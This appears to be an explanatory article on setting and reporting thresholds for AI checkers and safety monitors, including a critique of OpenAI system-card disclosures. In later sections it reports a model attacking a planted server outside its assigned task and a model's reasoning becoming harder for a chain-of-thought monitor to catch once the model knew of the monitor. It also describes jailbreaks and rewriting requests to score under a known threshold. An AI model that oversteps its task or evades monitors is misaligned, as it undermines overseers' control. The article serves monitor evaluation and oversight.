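Anyone preparing to use a checker should draw a separate curve for each important subgroup and source, and mark the chosen threshold on every curve. For a citation checker, the groups might be fields and publication years. For a lie detector, they might be the model under test and the subject of the lie. A small group can look worse than it is by chance. If a checker has a true false positive rate of 1% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 300 negatives, there is about an even chance that at least one group will show a rate above 2%. Anyone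 who finds a surprising result in one group should check it on a second sample before acting on it.

It also helps to keep some kinds of cases out of the development data and use them only for testing. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using only short prompts, then tested them on long prompts, conversations and known jailbreaks. Probes built for short prompts often failed on long ones. If all the data had been short prompts, the developers would have discovered this only once the probes were in use. Inputs that someone has adapted to get past the checker need a separate test.

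Rescoring a fixed, private set of a few hundred labelled cases every month and after every update will show whether the checker has changed. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the scores beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the checker. The set provides no information about new kinds of case.

A fresh sample of negatives can show whether the false positive rate has changed. When positives are rare, reviewers' labels on the flagged cases are enough, and the rate is roughly the number of false alarms divided by the total number of cases. If positives are common, someone has to label a random sample of all the traffic.

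Operators should label a random sample of the items that score below the threshold, weighted as described earlier. Without these labels, a checker that has stopped working can look like one with nothing to find. The linear probe on Kimi K3 raised no false alarms but missed five out of six false answers, so its operator would have seen only a short queue of correct flags.

Comparing score distributions over time needs no labels, so the operator can do it every day. The operator records the share of cases that score above the threshold, the shares above a few other scores, and the share that the checker leaves undecided. When Kim and colleagues moved their rule-based citation tool from machine learning to biomedical references, the undecided share rose from 14% to 42%, a clear sign that the tool was poorly suited to the new references.

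When positives are rare, a stable score distribution is weaker evidence that the threshold still works. If the checker in the 100,000-case example no longer caught any positives, its daily flags at the middle threshold would drop from 1,069 to 999, which most operators would attribute to normal daily variation.

### Deciding when to choose again

The operator should write down in advance what will trigger choosing a new threshold. Otherwise it's easy to explain away each bad month. After any change to the model, the prompt, the input format or the lookup services, the operator should rerun the fixed set before the new version goes live. For gradual changes, the trigger can be a count.

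Suppose a checker's false positive rate is capped at 1%, so it should flag about 10 of every 1,000 negatives. The operator samples 1,000 negatives each month and investigates if the checker flags 18 or more. If the true rate is still exactly 1%, this rule would lead to an investigation about once in 70 months. If the rate doubled to 2%, the chance of an investigation would be about 70% in the first month and 91% within two. Lowering the trigger to 12 flags would catch the doubling sooner, but it would also cause false alarms in about three months out of ten when the rate is still 1%.

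Recall also needs triggers, such as a minimum number of known positives caught in the fixed set and a limit on the misses found below the threshold.

When a trigger goes off, the operator first needs to run a new sweep on recent labelled cases. If recall at the permitted false positive rate is about the same as before, the scores have only shifted, and a new threshold will restore the old performance. Like the original, the new threshold needs its own threshold-setting data and test. If recall at that rate has fallen, as it did for the classifier that uses unrelated questions, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The affected cases should then go to human reviewers or a different checker. For GPT-5.1, that would mean not using its verdicts on papers from 2025.

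## What to publish, and how to read an incomplete report

Readers of an evaluation usually have different costs, base rates and reviewers from the people who ran it, so they need enough information to redo the calculations. The table lists the minimum to publish. The last column gives the nearest item in STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of medical test accuracy.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it | STARD 2015 item |
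|---|---|---|
| The curve, with the scores and labels behind it or the four counts at each threshold | To pick a different threshold | 23 |
| What counts as a positive, who labelled the cases, and the unit of decision | To tell whether the rates describe what a reviewer will open | 10b, 11 |
| Numbers of positives and negatives, by kind and source | To compute intervals and the test set's base rate | 20, 21 |
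| How someone chose the threshold, and on which data | To judge whether the figures are too optimistic | 12a |
| Recall and false positive rate at that threshold, with intervals | To know what to expect on new cases | 24 |
| Precision at two or three stated base rates | To estimate how many flags will be right | none |
| Treatment of abstentions and failed calls | To see whether the hard cases are missing | 15, 16 |
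| Checker version, prompt and settings | To run the same checker | 10a |
| Dates of the test and of the cases | To spot drift and training cutoffs | 8 |

Apart from the curve, all of this fits in a paragraph. For an invented citation checker, it might read:

> We tested version 2.1 (prompt in the appendix) on 3 November 2026. The test set had 400 fabricated and 1,600 genuine references, all from 2025 papers. Two librarians labelled each reference. We set the threshold at 0.82 in advance, using 1,000 other genuine references and a 2% cap on false positives. The checker flagged 340 fabricated references (85%, 95% interval 81% to 88%) and 16 genuine ones (1.0%, interval 0.6% to 1.6%). These counts include 22 undecided references, which go to a reviewer. Precision would be 63% if 2% of references were fabricated and 30% if 0.5% were.

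### The medical checklists

The most useful STARD item to borrow is 12a, under which authors should define and justify the cut-off and say whether they fixed it in advance or found it by exploring the data. They may report an exploratory cut-off as long as they label it as one. The label matters because, as Arredondo Montero found, reviewers tend to assume that a reported threshold was fixed in advance.

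Item 23 of STARD accepts either a table of test results against true condition or the distribution of the results. The distribution is better for a checker, because readers can't use a table at one cut-off to work out the results at another. STARD has no item for precision at other base rates. This omission matters more for checkers, because people who build benchmarks usually choose the share of positives themselves, while medical researchers can often recruit patients in the kind of clinic where doctors will use the test.

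STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD for AI-based tests, adds or modifies 18 items covering the datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and algorithmic bias. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. A paper following it should report whether the model outputs probabilities or classes and, if classes, how the researchers chose the thresholds. It should also report confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

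These rules are for medical research, so people who build proof verifiers or lie detectors don't have to follow them. But most of the items still apply if you replace "patient" with "case" and "reference standard" with "label".

### What OpenAI publishes about its monitors

AI developers publish some figures on their own checkers in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 17, 2025) describes a two-stage monitor for biological weapons risks. A fast topical classifier passes content about biology to a reasoning model, which determines whether the content is dangerous enough to block.

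| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

The two rows come from different test sets. For the topical classifier, OpenAI used cases that represent its production traffic, with synthetic labels. For the reasoning monitor, it built a deliberately hard set that biology experts labelled. This set included borderline cases and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Multiplying the two recalls therefore doesn't give the recall of the whole system. The 4% of biology content that the first stage misses may be mostly harmless.

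By June 2026, OpenAI was publishing less about the same kind of system. Its card for the GPT-5.6 preview gives recall for both stages together, which is the right thing to measure in a cascade. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 81.6% for cybersecurity. But the card doesn't report false alarms, and recall alone isn't enough to judge a monitor, because one that blocked every conversation would have 100% recall.

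| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | yes | yes |
| Precision or false positive rate | precision | neither |
| Numbers of positives and negatives | no | no |
| Intervals | no | no |
| Curve | no | no |
| How OpenAI chose the threshold | first stage only | no |
| Unit of decision | unclear | separate figures for prompts and responses, and an undefined "overall" |
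| Abstentions and failures | "system reliability" above 99.9%, undefined | no |
| Date of the test | no | no |

For the topical classifier, OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall. The description suggests that it chose the threshold on the same cases that produced the 96.0%. If so, recall on new traffic could be slightly lower. The difference would be negligible with a large test set, but the card doesn't give the set's size.

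Other cards from 2026 contain claims that are even harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor but gives no performance figures. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its expert testing campaigns, but doesn't give their number. OpenAI had also used the cyber campaigns to check successive versions of the safeguards, so these jailbreaks were no longer new cases by the final test.

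The GPT-5.5 card also shows why the tested version matters. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it supplied for retesting had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final version worked.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says its reasoning monitor has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). But the safeguards section of the GPT-5.5 card gives no recall, precision or false positive rate, so readers have no baseline for the comparison.

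Large developers can report more fully. Google's researchers published separate false positive rates on several kinds of harmless prompt for their Gemini probes, and Anthropic's researchers published recall at three false positive rates when someone asked for it in a forum post.

#### Fewer flags

The Astra card gives counts for one important comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would continue each one. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

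Readers can use the counts to check whether the difference could be due to chance. The least favourable case for the comparison is that no task was flagged for both models. Even then, if the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least as uneven as 73 to 34 would happen less than once in 1,000 times.

The flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol, because the number of flags also depends on the monitor's recall. The monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the counts could be the same even if both models misbehaved equally often. Other tests make some improvement likely. For example, Sol attacked a planted server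 outside its assigned task in 55.4% of runs on very hard hacking problems, and Astra never did.

### Recovering missing figures

A reader can often calculate what a report leaves out. The formula for precision from recall, the false positive rate and an assumed base rate is in the opening section. Solving it for the false positive rate gives

$$f = r\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

where $P$ is precision, $r$ is recall and $b$ is the base rate of the *test set*. The last factor is the number of false alarms per correct flag.

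For the reasoning monitor in the 2025 card, that factor is 0.353/0.647, or 0.55. If 250 of 1,000 test cases were dangerous, the monitor would catch about 210 of them and raise about 114 false alarms among the other 750, a false positive rate of 15%. The card doesn't give the test set's base rate, so a reader can only try several base rates.

| Dangerous share of the test set | False positive rate | Precision if 1% of the content reaching the monitor is dangerous |
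|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

Because one number is missing, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 5% to 46%. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test and ordinary biology questions should cause fewer false alarms. Measuring how many fewer would require a separate test on ordinary questions.

The topical classifier is easier to work with because its test set resembles real traffic. It flags a share $b\,r/P$ of traffic, which is 1.3 times the share about biology. If 5% of traffic is about biology, the classifier sends 6.5% to the second stage, and its false positive rate is 1.8%. OpenAI knows the actual share and could publish the second stage's workload without revealing anything about how to avoid it.

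If a report gives F1 and recall but not precision, precision is

$$P = \frac{F_1\,r}{2r-F_1}$$

The same formula can check a table for errors. For the topical classifier, 0.834 and 0.960 give 0.737, which matches the published precision.

#### Counts from percentages

A percentage with one decimal place rules out some small test sets. The 81.6% recall in the GPT-5.6 card could come from as few as 38 cases, with 31 caught. The 95% interval would then run from 66% to 92%. With 816 caught out of 1,000, it would run from 79% to 84%.

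Related percentages can help narrow down an unreported sample size. Recall was 81.0% for the model's responses on cybersecurity and 81.6% overall. If both figures describe the same set of conversations, the counts behind them differ by at least one conversation. Allowing for rounding, the true gap is under 0.7 percentage points, so the set has at least 143 conversations. An interval for recall on a set of about that size would run from roughly 74% to 88%.

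#### Figures that can't be separated

Some summary scores don't let readers recover the rates that went into them. OpenAI uses a score called g-mean² to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. It is recall multiplied by the share of negatives that the monitor doesn't flag. A score of 0.72 could mean 90% recall with a 20% false positive rate, or 73% recall with a 1% false positive rate, and these monitors would be very different to operate. In March 2026, OpenAI plotted the two rates alongside the score and warned that one recall figure was based on few positives. The main graph in the Astra card shows only the combined score.

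In the Astra card, OpenAI omits results for some of these tests when there are fewer than three positives. The rule is sensible, but three is a very low minimum, because a monitor that catches all three positives could still have a true recall as low as 29%.

### What a developer can reasonably withhold

OpenAI says in several of these cards that it leaves out details that could help attackers. The concern is reasonable for some details. In one experiment in the Astra card, OpenAI instructed the model to attack a planted server while a monitor read only its chain of thought, and the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told the model that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions, recall fell substantially, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. Publishing what a monitor can't see could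 therefore make the monitor less effective against both models and people.

A threshold is usually less sensitive than recall for each type of attack, which shows an attacker which type to try. A threshold of 0.83 is little use to an attacker who can't see the scores, but it becomes useful if they can run the checker privately, for example because its weights are public, and keep rewriting a request until it scores just below 0.83.

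The false positive rate on ordinary traffic is safe to publish, because it measures how often harmless use is flagged and gives an attacker almost no help. The GPT-5.6 card omits it, yet includes recall, which shows that nearly one in five of the dangerous cybersecurity cases in the test got through. The numbers of test cases, the intervals, the date and the method of choosing the threshold are also safe to publish. A ROC curve without marked threshold values is safe too, at least for the test set as a whole.

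OpenAI describes the thresholds for its misalignment monitor in external products only as "conservative". The context suggests that the monitor flags readily, but the word could also mean that the monitor rarely interrupts users. With a false positive rate, readers could tell which meaning is intended, and OpenAI would not have to disclose the threshold.

Developers can show the sensitive parts to outside evaluators under an agreement. To prove later that they fixed a threshold in advance, they can also publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, before the test. They compute it from a file containing the threshold, the test plan and a long random string. The hash reveals none of these, but an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has changed it. The random string prevents an attacker from finding the threshold by hashing every plausible value.

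### Signs that a figure should not be relied on

- Recall appears without a false positive rate or precision.
- Precision or F1 appears without the test set's base rate.
- Accuracy is no higher than a checker that flags nothing would get.
- An AUROC appears without recall at any usable false positive rate.
- Percentages appear without counts.
- The claimed false positive rate is smaller than one divided by the number of negatives.
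- A rate of 0% or 100% appears without an interval.
- The threshold is the best one on the same cases that produced the results.
- Recall is per conversation but false positives are per message or per token.
- The negatives are much easier than the ones the checker will meet.
- The results leave out abstentions or failed calls.
- Developers used the test cases to fix the checker before the final test.
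- The comparison is with an earlier checker whose figures nobody published.
- The report names a hosted model but gives no version, prompt or test date.
- The report treats fewer flags as less misbehaviour without measuring recall again.
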